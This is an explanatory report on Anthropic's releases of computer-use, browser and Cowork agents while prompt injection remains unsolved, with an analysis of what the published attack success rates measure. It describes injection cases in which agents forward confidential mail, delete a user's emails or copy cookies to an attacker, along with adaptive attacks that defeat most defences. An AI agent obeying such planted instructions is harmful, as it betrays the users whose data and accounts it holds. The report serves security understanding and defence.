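# Releasing AI agents with disclosed but unsolved security vulnerabilities

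## What is prompt injection, and why is it not fixed like an ordinary bug?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking, typing, running code or sending messages. A browser agent reads and acts on web pages, often in the user's logged-in browser, where it can reach the user's email, shopping accounts and company files. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user.

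Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an agent that operates a computer in October 2024 and a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025. It said at the time that prompt injection remained unsolved, and starting with Claude for Chrome it also published how often test attacks succeeded. A company that knows of a serious security hole in its software can usually fix it before release, but prompt injection has no such fix because of how language models process text.

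The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complained that many people confuse it with jailbreaking. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas jailbreaking is the user's own attempt to trick the model, for instance into giving forbidden advice.

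### How an attack enters a task

Anthropic gave an everyday example in November 2025. A user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor enquiry but contains text that the user cannot see and that Claude processes like any other text. The hidden text is an instruction to forward emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the attack works, Claude forwards them and then drafts the replies, and the user may notice nothing.

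The attack happens when the agent reads text the attacker wrote. An email is enough to put that text in front of the model, so the attacker needs no password and no access to the user's computer. The agent already has permission to read the mailbox and send mail, and it uses both permissions for the attacker without breaking into anything.

What an attacker can gain depends on what the agent can do. In the mildest cases, the attack affects only one answer. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV that gets an automated screening system to approve the application. An agent with more tools can be made to leak private data, delete files or make payments. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised developers to assume that an attacker could do whatever direct access to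 the agent's tools would allow.

Browser agents are more exposed than most because every page, advertisement and embedded document they load may come from a stranger, and they can take many kinds of action in response. The attack also scales well. Anthropic noted in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report it published with that model in July 2026) that a single set of instructions on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are.

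### Commands and data in one stream

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the email all go into the same sequence. The model then predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time, and some of those tokens make up the agent's next action. Nothing in this process guarantees that the model will treat the user's text as a command and the email's text only as material to read.

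Developers can put labels around untrusted text or add a warning that it is only data, but the labels are also text in the sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes such measures as useful engineering practice that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

SQL injection is a bug with an ordinary fix. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its code pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a database command. A visitor can then type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains. Rewriting the faulty lines this way closes the hole for every possible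 input.

This works because SQL has a strict grammar, so software can tell where a command ends and a value begins. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The sentence "please send the contract to Maria" could be an attack, a request the user would want carried out, or a line in an old thread that needs no action. The user's task makes these even harder to tell apart. An agent that drafts replies to meeting requests, for example, can't do its job if it ignores the requests in emails.

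A list of forbidden phrases does not help much, since an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. Developers can instead train the model to resist injections. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for refusing to comply with them. This makes the model less likely to obey an attacker, but it does not guarantee that the model will refuse every injection. When an attack succeeds, there is no faulty line of code to rewrite.

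David C therefore proposed a different comparison. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer privileges than the program tricks it into acting for them. Engineers can normally fix this flaw, but David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and the sensible course is to limit the harm it can do when confused. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

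### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's secrets, and send them to the attacker.

A useful browser agent usually combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. It can reach private data because it works in a browser where the user is already logged in. The web pages it reads are untrusted almost by definition. It can send information out by filling in a form, writing a message or just opening a web address, since the address can carry data to whoever runs the site. A mailbox alone supplies all three, because old messages are private, strangers can send new ones, and the agent can reply.

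Taking away any one of the three stops this kind of theft, and Willison regards that as the only reliable prevention. The ability to send data out is generally the easiest to restrict. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running collection on his blog, Willison welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode of June 2026 because it limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make, using fixed rules that clever wording cannot override. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but using them to get data out is much harder. The mode also removes some functions, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was not meant for everyone. Such limits are especially restrictive for a browser agent, because people want it mainly to open pages and fill in forms.

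The trifecta describes data theft. An injected instruction can also cause an agent to delete files or buy something, which requires neither private data nor a channel back to the attacker.

### What "unsolved" means

Prompt injection is unsolved in the sense that nobody has a method that guarantees an agent will not follow an attacker's instructions. Attack success rates have fallen a long way, and nearly all known attacks fail against the best-defended agents of 2026. But Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

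A small failure rate is more serious when an attacker can exploit it. If a model misreads one invoice in a hundred by accident, the errors fall more or less at random and a business can plan for them. An attacker looks for the one input in a hundred that works and then uses it repeatedly. Willison has written that 99% is a failing grade in application security, and Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

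Even a test in which every attack fails does not show that prompt injection is solved. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which had attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 720 times using 72 scenarios. No attack succeeded against the newest models running in auto mode, a setting in which a classifier approves or blocks each action. An Anthropic employee said the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also could not see auto mode stopping one type of attack, in which a malicious software package looks like a normal part of the job.

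Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. The figure also applies only to attacks like those tested, and real attackers can invent others. In a 2025 study cited in Anthropic's system card, Nasr and colleagues got past published defences by adapting their attacks to them. Solving the problem would require an argument that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

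### Whether a solution is possible in principle

"We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case," the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in July 2026 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, on the blog Schneier on Security. He added that developers were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. He was commenting on a benchmark in which the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The news site The Decoder was more optimistic in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though it also mentioned OpenAI's statement that the problem may never be fully solved.

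A reader replied under Schneier's post that the paper he linked to dealt with jailbreaks and did not prove the claim. The reader accepted that models working on a single undifferentiated stream of tokens may always be confusable, but thought other architectures were possible. Schneier himself had been less certain in January. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, he and Barath Raghavan called the problem unsolvable for today's models, but wrote "We honestly don't know" about whether a model that takes commands and untrusted input through one channel could ever be immune.

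A more direct attempt at a proof came from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Inside a model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and in a standard model the word "send" starts out as the same vector whether the user or an attacker wrote it. Now imagine a detector that sees only such internal representations and has to judge whether each one came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

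½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce identical representations to 1 when they never overlap. Only with no overlap at all can the error be zero. For the starting vectors there is plainly overlap: Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also turned up in ordinary user messages. For the model's deeper layers they assume it. The last step of the proof concerns training. A developer can train on a finite number of phrasings, an attacker has an unlimited supply, and good behaviour on the former does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

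The theorem rules out only a guarantee obtained by training. It doesn't show that every model has an exploitable hole or how often attacks will succeed. The property it concerns also doesn't fit the email example well. Pant and colleagues require that an agent's decisions stay the same when someone re-encodes the same content, for example in another alphabet or with meaningless characters at the end. A hidden command to forward confidential mail changes the content itself, so an agent could obey it without violating their definition.

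They also name designs to which the theorem does not apply. These include separate processing of trusted and untrusted text, internal barriers that stop untrusted text from influencing decisions, and an outside program that authorises each action. Early versions exist. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the architecture of several small open models so that a token in the data gets a different vector from the same token in an instruction. It applied a fixed rotation to the data vectors, and the surrounding software, not the model, decides which text counts as data. Without any training against attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. The model can tell the two kinds of text apart but still sometimes follows instructions in the data.

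*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a design that places the defense outside the model. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone. Another reads the untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. In the email example, the hidden text could not add a forwarding step to the plan. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on a standard test set, and agents using it completed only slightly fewer tasks. It is harder to apply to browsing, because an agent often cannot know its next step until it has seen the page.

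*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can mislead even an agent that follows no outside instructions, so perfect separation would still leave a gap. An agent that pays invoices might ignore every command in an email and still pay a false invoice into the account printed on it. Schneier's sentence therefore fairly describes today's single-stream models, if "preventing" attacks means guaranteeing that none succeed. The question is open for other designs, whose developers would have to show that these designs can still do what people want from a browser agent.

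### Two kinds of disclosure

In computer security, "disclosure" normally concerns a single flaw. A researcher reports it to the company, the company repairs it, and the details become public. This happens with AI agents too. In July 2026 Willison wrote about how the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude's chat product to leak a user's name, home city and employer through a gap in its rules for opening web links. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the gap by tightening the rules.

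Anthropic also publishes a general failure rate. In November 2025 it reported that 1.4% of test attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension with the newest safeguards on. This figure gives customers an idea of the risk without showing attackers how to carry out an attack, but it doesn't lead to a repair. Keeping a specific flaw secret for some weeks makes sense because a patch is on the way. No such patch is coming for the general weakness, so a company has to decide whether to release the agent anyway and what to tell people about it. The July repair of a specific flaw closed one route for stolen data to leave Claude, but the model remained just as susceptible to hidden instructions.

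## What did Anthropic release, and what did it disclose each time?

### Computer use for developers, October 2024

Anthropic released its first agent of this kind as a public beta on 22 October 2024. It was built on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic called the new ability "computer use". A developer's software sends the model a screenshot. The model works out how far to move the cursor and replies with a command, such as a click or text to type. The software carries out the command and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task ends.

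According to TechRepublic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*, developers could reach the model through Anthropic's API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. The ordinary Claude apps got a version without computer use. Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers had to provide the computer, since Anthropic hosted no machines for the model to control. Anthropic supplied a demonstration program that ran a Linux desktop in a container, which isolates the agent from the rest of the developer's machine. Developers who built their own products chose what the agent could reach and whether it had to ask a person before acting.

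The agent was slow and made many mistakes. It completed 14.9% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, compared with about 72% for people. It reached 22% when Anthropic let it take up to 50 steps instead of 15. *Developing a computer use model*, the post Anthropic published with the release, describes a demonstration in which Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost all the footage. In another, it stopped working on a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

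In the post, Anthropic also warned briefly that Claude might encounter prompt injections because it reads screenshots from computers connected to the internet, and told users to "take the relevant precautions". Willison found a more direct warning in the documentation and the demonstration program, in a red box headed "Caution". Anthropic acknowledged there that Claude would sometimes obey commands on a web page or in an image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions.

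Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical report on the new model, recommends that developers run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one), limit its access to sensitive data, let it reach only the internet domains it needs, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. In its documentation, Anthropic also asked developers to tell their users about the risks and get their consent before turning on computer use.

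The post and the addendum disclose the weakness and describe how to limit the damage, but neither gives an attack success rate. Anthropic wrote in the addendum that it had built internal sets of test attacks and trained the model on hostile interactions, and that the model had become better at resisting attacks, but it published no results. The addendum attributes prompt injection to "a malicious user", and the improvement it reports is in handling hostile prompts from a user. For an agent, text that a stranger has planted on a web page is the more important case.

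Four months later, Anthropic published test results in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The test had 176 computer tasks involving programming, web browsing and email, each containing a prompt injection. Without safeguards, 26% of the attacks succeeded. Extra training and classifiers that could halt the agent in the middle of a task reduced this to 12%, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. In one successful attack, a user asked Claude what a website recommended. Claude followed the site's directions and copied the user's private cookies (data that sites store in the browser) into the attacker's page.

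Claude for Chrome followed six months later. It was the first new agent product for which Anthropic included a failure rate in the launch announcement, though Anthropic had already published one for an earlier agent.

### Claude for Chrome, August 2025

Anthropic announced the browser extension on 26 August 2025 as a research preview, a labelled trial with limited access. The first 1,000 users came from its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Others could join a waiting list, PPC Land (2025) reported. The extension put Claude in a panel beside the web page. Claude could see what the user saw, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic said early versions had shown promise in managing calendars, scheduling meetings, drafting email replies and testing websites.

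This changed where the agent ran as well as who used it. In 2024 Anthropic had advised developers to keep the agent on a separate machine with little sensitive data, but the extension runs in the user's everyday browser, which is already logged in to accounts that hold such data.

By default, Claude needed the user's permission for each website, and the user could withdraw it at any time. Claude also asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) reported that Anthropic blocked the agent entirely from some categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated material.

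Anthropic warned that injected instructions could make the agent delete files, steal data or carry out financial transactions. It also reported that, in 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with the new safeguards.

In one test, Anthropic's staff sent a malicious email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Claude read it while processing the user's inbox and followed the instruction, deleting the user's emails without asking for confirmation.

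Both rates come from "autonomous mode", in which the extension acts without human intervention. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, pointed out that Anthropic did not recommend this mode and that the default required much more from the user. In the default mode, a user asked to approve the deletion might have stopped it or approved it anyway, so the 11.2% does not show how often an attack would have succeeded in that mode.

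Anthropic also reported that the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types. The 123 cases are a better guide to the risk at launch because they covered a wider range of attacks and about one in nine still succeeded.

Anthropic called 11.2% a meaningful improvement over its existing computer use capability, which developers had already been using for ten months. The company said it had limited the new trial so that it could learn from real use, and promised to work to "get these percentages much closer to zero" before a wider release.

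Willison praised Anthropic for devoting most of the announcement to security risks and called its approach the "most open-eyed" he had seen. He still considered 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. Two days earlier he had written that he expected agents in browser extensions to be impossible to build safely, and the announcement did not change his mind.

### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic's *Release notes* record that the trial expanded to 10,000 Max subscribers on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the launch. The rest of the Max subscribers on the waiting list got access on 29 September.

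The agent could also do more on its own. From 16 September it could continue a long task while the user looked at another tab. From 29 September it could work across several tabs while the user did something else, and notify them when it needed permission. The entries for these dates give no new attack success rate.

Whether this kept the August promise is debatable. The extension was still a research preview limited to one expensive plan, so Anthropic could reasonably say that the wider release had not yet happened. But the number of users increased tenfold about ten weeks before the company announced that its safeguards were much better.

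That announcement came on 24 November, when Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to all Max subscribers. It said its progress against prompt injection had informed the decision. With the new safeguards, the attack success rate was 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4% for Haiku 4.5. Users could choose among these models, so their risk depended partly on whether they chose the strongest or the fastest. Anthropic added that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem" and that no browser agent was immune.

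In August, Claude had by default asked users to confirm each high-risk action. The beta also let them approve a plan at the start and have Claude carry out the entire task within the plan's limits without further questions. Users could also schedule recurring tasks.

On 18 December, less than four months after the trial with 1,000 people, Anthropic extended the beta to all its paid plans, including Pro, at $20 a month, and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users* (2025) noted that users could also now record a series of steps to teach Claude to repeat them. Administrators could now turn the extension off for a whole organisation or restrict it to approved sites. The release notes for that day include no new failure rate.

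### Claude Cowork, January 2026

Claude Cowork is the same kind of agent, but it works with files on a user's computer. Anthropic built it on the same foundations as Claude Code for people who do not program. Anthropic first released it on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Max subscribers with Apple computers.

Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes how Claude can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. Its examples include sorting downloads and turning screenshots of receipts into a list of expenses. Claude can also use connectors, which link it to outside services such as Gmail or Slack, and users can pair it with the Chrome extension to give it access to the web.

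Claude could access only the folders and connectors the user had selected, and it asked before taking significant actions. To limit leaks, Cowork's default settings also allowed it to send data only to a specific list of internet domains (Willison, 2026), but researchers found a way round this within two days of the launch.

Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if told to, and might misunderstand what the user wanted. It mentioned prompt injection separately, saying that it had built sophisticated defences but that agent safety was "still an active area of development in the industry". The announcement gave no attack success rate. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported that Anthropic used a support page to advise users to be careful about sharing sensitive files and to let Claude visit only trusted sites.

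Anthropic's disclosure for Cowork was less informative than its two main Chrome announcements of 2025. In November it had promised to keep publishing its progress, partly to help customers make informed decisions. Cowork customers who wanted to know how often attacks succeeded had to look in a model's system card. According to VentureBeat, the card released with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February showed that persistent attackers got past the defences more than half the time. That is far higher than the 1.4% for the browser extension, though the two figures come from different tests.

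Anthropic widened access to Cowork faster than it had for the extension. Pro subscribers got it on 16 January, four days after its release, and Team and Enterprise customers got it on 23 January. A Windows version followed on 10 February. On 9 April Anthropic declared the desktop product generally available, meaning it was no longer a trial.

Users also had fewer chances to watch the agent work. Cowork gained scheduled tasks in February. When it came to phones and the web in July, it could run on Anthropic's servers while the user's computer was off. In October, Anthropic made running on its servers the default for new tasks on individual plans.

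*Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's current guidance, points out that moving the work to the company's servers does not solve prompt injection. The isolated environment protects the user's computer from code that Claude runs, but Claude can still read a hostile email and act through the accounts the user has connected.

Users can now choose to approve actions themselves, let an automated check approve them, or skip approvals. The automated check does not cover connector tools that a user has set to "always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive. Claude needs explicit permission to permanently delete a file, except when it operates the computer through the screen.

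### Computer use for consumers, March 2026

Anthropic offered computer use to Pro and Max subscribers on 23 March 2026, seventeen months after the developers' beta. It was again a research preview, available in Cowork and Claude Code. heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code* reported that it worked only on Apple computers at first.

Claude uses a connector if it has one for the task. If not, it can work in the browser or control the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) also promoted remote use, in which a user sends a task from a phone and Claude carries it out on the computer at home.

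Claude asked for permission before opening each new application, and the user could stop it at any point. Some applications were off limits by default. Anthropic also scanned the model's internal activity for signs of prompt injection while Claude worked. The company warned that Claude could make mistakes and that threats were "constantly evolving", and recommended starting with trusted applications and avoiding sensitive data. As with Cowork, the announcement included no attack success rate.

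The consumer version dropped the first precaution on the 2024 list, the dedicated virtual machine. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is no sandbox, or protective barrier, between Claude and the user's applications. Permission for one application can also affect another. For instance, if Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the new window but cannot stop the link from opening.

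Without a virtual machine, a successful attack on the consumer version could reach more of what the user cares about. That version was not necessarily more dangerous overall, because the safeguards had improved since 2024. Anthropic was still more cautious with computer use than with its other features. In late 2026 computer use remained in beta, and customers on the Team and Enterprise plans could not use it.

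### General availability and automatic approval, August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic made the Chrome extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, generally available on every paid plan. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, said that Claude no longer needed the user's approval for every action. Instead, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two do not match. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves.

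Anthropic said its improved defences gave it the confidence to release the extension more widely. No attack succeeded against its three newest general models on the test it had first developed for the 2025 trial, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore retired that test and reported results from a harder one. With all safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity.

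The new results also cast doubt on the 1.4% attack success rate that Anthropic had published for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. When Anthropic ran the harder test on that model with the best safeguards of that time, 16.7% of attacks succeeded. The two tests differed in several ways, but a customer who had taken 1.4% as a lasting measure of the risk would have underestimated it.

Anthropic has since let software approve more actions in place of the user. For many customers, the extension's side panel now runs as a Cowork session, with automatic approval as the default. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the automated check covers submitting a form, sending a message and downloading a file. Claude still asks the user before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as buying something or sharing personal data. Organisations on the Enterprise plan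 must turn on the extension before their members can use it.

Anthropic blocked financial sites in the 2025 trial, but Claude can now open them with the user's permission. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, or with medical information, legal documents or work accounts that contain sensitive company data. It says that users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf.

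The guidance gives another rate, below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, based on an internal test that combines attack techniques known to work. It also warns that the risk is "not zero", because new kinds of attack may appear that the tests did not cover. The page still describes the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser", although Anthropic has announced that it is generally available.

### How audience, autonomy and disclosure changed

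The attack success rates Anthropic published for the Chrome extension fell as the company gave the extension to more people and let it do more without asking permission. The tests became harder over the same period, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable. Anthropic launched Cowork and consumer computer use with warnings but no attack success rates.

| Release | Who could use it | What the agent could do without asking | Attack success rate published at launch |
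|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, October 2024 | Developers | Whatever the developer allowed | None; 26% without safeguards and 12% with them, published February 2025 for a newer model |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Lower-risk actions on permitted sites | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them (autonomous mode) |
| Chrome beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | A whole task, if the user had approved the plan | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
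| Chrome beta, December 2025 | All paid plans | As in November | No new rate in the release notes |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Max subscribers; all paid plans after 11 days | Less significant actions in chosen folders and connectors | None |
| Consumer computer use, March 2026 | Pro and Max subscribers | Actions in applications the user had approved | None |
| Claude in Chrome, general availability, August 2026 | All paid plans | Actions that a classifier had approved | 0% for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

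## What do the published attack success rates measure?

Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome with an attack success rate of 11.2%, which is the share of test attacks that worked. Every test contained an attack, so the rate measures how often attacks succeed once they reach the agent. It does not measure how often attacks reach the agent, so it is not a prediction of the share of users or tasks that attackers will hijack.

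### From a rate to a number of hijacks

Estimating how many attacks will succeed takes two more quantities: how much the agents read, and how much of that is hostile.

expected successes = pages read × share of pages carrying an attack × attack success rate

Only the two success rates in the following example are real. Each user's agent reads 100 pages a day, and one page in 10,000 carries an attack. The small release has 1,000 users and the launch rate of 11.2%. The large release has a million users and a rate of 0.3%, Anthropic's August 2026 figure for Claude Fable 5.

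| | 1,000 users at 11.2% | 1,000,000 users at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read per day | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Hostile pages among them | 10 | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks per day | about 1 | about 30 |
| Average wait for one user | about 2.4 years | about 91 years |

Each user of the large release is about 37 times safer, but attackers succeed about 27 times as often overall because there are a thousand times as many users. The total matters for counting victims, but someone deciding whether to install the extension cares mostly about the risk to one user.

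The share of hostile pages is the weakest part of the estimate. Anthropic's success rates don't measure it, and it may rise as agents become more common, because attackers gain more from planting instructions on a public page when more agents might read it. If the share rose to one page in 1,000, the million users would suffer 300 hijacks a day, even with the same success rate. The share also differs between people. An agent that works only on a company's internal website may never encounter an attack, while a finance director's agent may encounter one every week.

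The success rate also counts a trivial hijack the same as a disastrous one. Anthropic judged the successful attacks on Fable 5 to be low in severity, and 30 such attacks could do less harm in total than the theft of one person's mailbox.

Attack success rates also depend on which attacks are counted. In its November 2025 browser test, Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks on each model by the number that model encountered. Excluding attacks the model never saw is sensible, because an agent that gets lost before it opens a hostile email has not resisted anything. But two models with the same rate can expose their users to different risks if one reaches more hostile pages. When Anthropic tested several models in August 2026, fewer attacks reached Claude Opus 4.5 than reached the newer models, and Opus 4.5 still had the highest success rate.

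### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic now usually reports two rates for each test. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario combines a task, such as answering email, with a place where the attacker can put text.

The share of attack attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes browser results for the older Opus 4.8, which faced ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. When the model had no safeguards and reasoned at length before acting, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 81 scenarios (63%).

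If every attempt had the same 31.5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.315)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have broken about 126 of the 129 scenarios. They broke only 81, so the successes must have clustered in some scenarios. The roughly 400 successes average about five in ten attempts for each scenario that broke, and the other 48 had none. Successes also clustered when Anthropic turned off extended reasoning. The per-attempt success rate was 17.8%, so attackers would have broken about 111 scenarios if the attempts had been independent, but they broke 60.

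The 31.5% is therefore an average across tasks where the agent resisted every attempt and tasks where attacks worked about half the time. An attacker who learns which tasks leave the agent most vulnerable will concentrate on them and succeed much more often than average.

The clustering is most extreme for Opus 5. In a test of computer use, Anthropic ran 200 attack attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Only 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. The overall rate therefore seriously underestimates the risk for a user whose work resembles that scenario.

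With only 14 scenarios, the per-scenario rate moves in steps of seven percentage points. In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that attackers broke 50.0% of computer-use scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In one scenario, successes rose from none in 200 attempts to one in 200, which was enough to count it as broken. The safeguards had not meaningfully weakened the model, and the per-attempt rate in the same test fell from 7.14% to 5.11%.

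A per-scenario rate also means little without the number of attempts made in each scenario, because a scenario with one success in 200 attempts counts the same as one with 200. More attempts can only raise the rate.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) welcomed the improvement over earlier models but pointed out that one attempt in 20 still worked, and that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed a third of the time. He concluded that developers should keep designing applications as if a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

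The 63% is easy to misread as a rate for hidden instructions alone. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* presented it as a result for prompt injection, which it explained as slipping hidden instructions into a prompt, but Anthropic's chart had the looser title "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks". The test came from Gray Swan, a security firm that collects attacks from thousands of expert red-teamers. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives two sets of results from it. One covers only instructions hidden in outside content. The other adds jailbreaks and "direct" injections, in which the attacker talks to the model as its user, and its success rates were higher for every model.

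The 63% is probably the rate for the combined set. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gave a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, counting only hidden instructions and correcting some grading errors in the benchmark. The 16.5% is more relevant to someone worried about strangers' web pages and emails.

The chart still helps show how repeated attempts affect the success rate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The actual rate was fairly close to this at ten attempts but far lower at 100, probably because of the clustering described above. Attacks succeed early in the weak scenarios, and many of the later attempts are spent on scenarios where the model keeps resisting. The 4.7% figure therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker, though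 persistence does not always succeed.

In some tests, an attacker that can keep trying succeeds most of the time. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios and refined its attack as it went. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker eventually broke 11 scenarios (78.6%). With safeguards, 9.7% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker eventually broke eight scenarios (57.1%). VentureBeat was referring to this result when it reported that persistent attackers beat the defences more than half the time.

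The attacker's position determines whether the success rate for one attempt or for many is more relevant. A hostile web page usually gets one chance with each visitor, so the per-attempt rate is a reasonable guide to that visitor's risk. Someone who can email the same person every day gets many chances. The owner of a popular page also gets many chances, spread over different people, and may not care which of them are affected. With a success rate of 1%, a page that 1,000 agents read would hijack about ten of them.

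### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The attacks used in a test matter at least as much as how often the tester repeats them. A static test replays a fixed collection of known attacks. This takes little effort and makes it easy to compare models, but developers can train their models and detectors on similar attacks, and real attackers can use others. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the model responds.

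In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks. Most had let almost no attacks through in their developers' own tests.

All the attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker writes a piece of text, tries it on the defended model, scores how close it came to working, and uses the most promising versions to write the next ones. The researchers automated this cycle in three ways and also ran a competition in which people did it by hand. They gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how many resources an attack would need.

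Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some defences add instructions that tell the model which text to trust or remind it of the user's task. Two of these let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard static test but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Another defence, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of the static attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Four others are detectors that screen text for attacks. Adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

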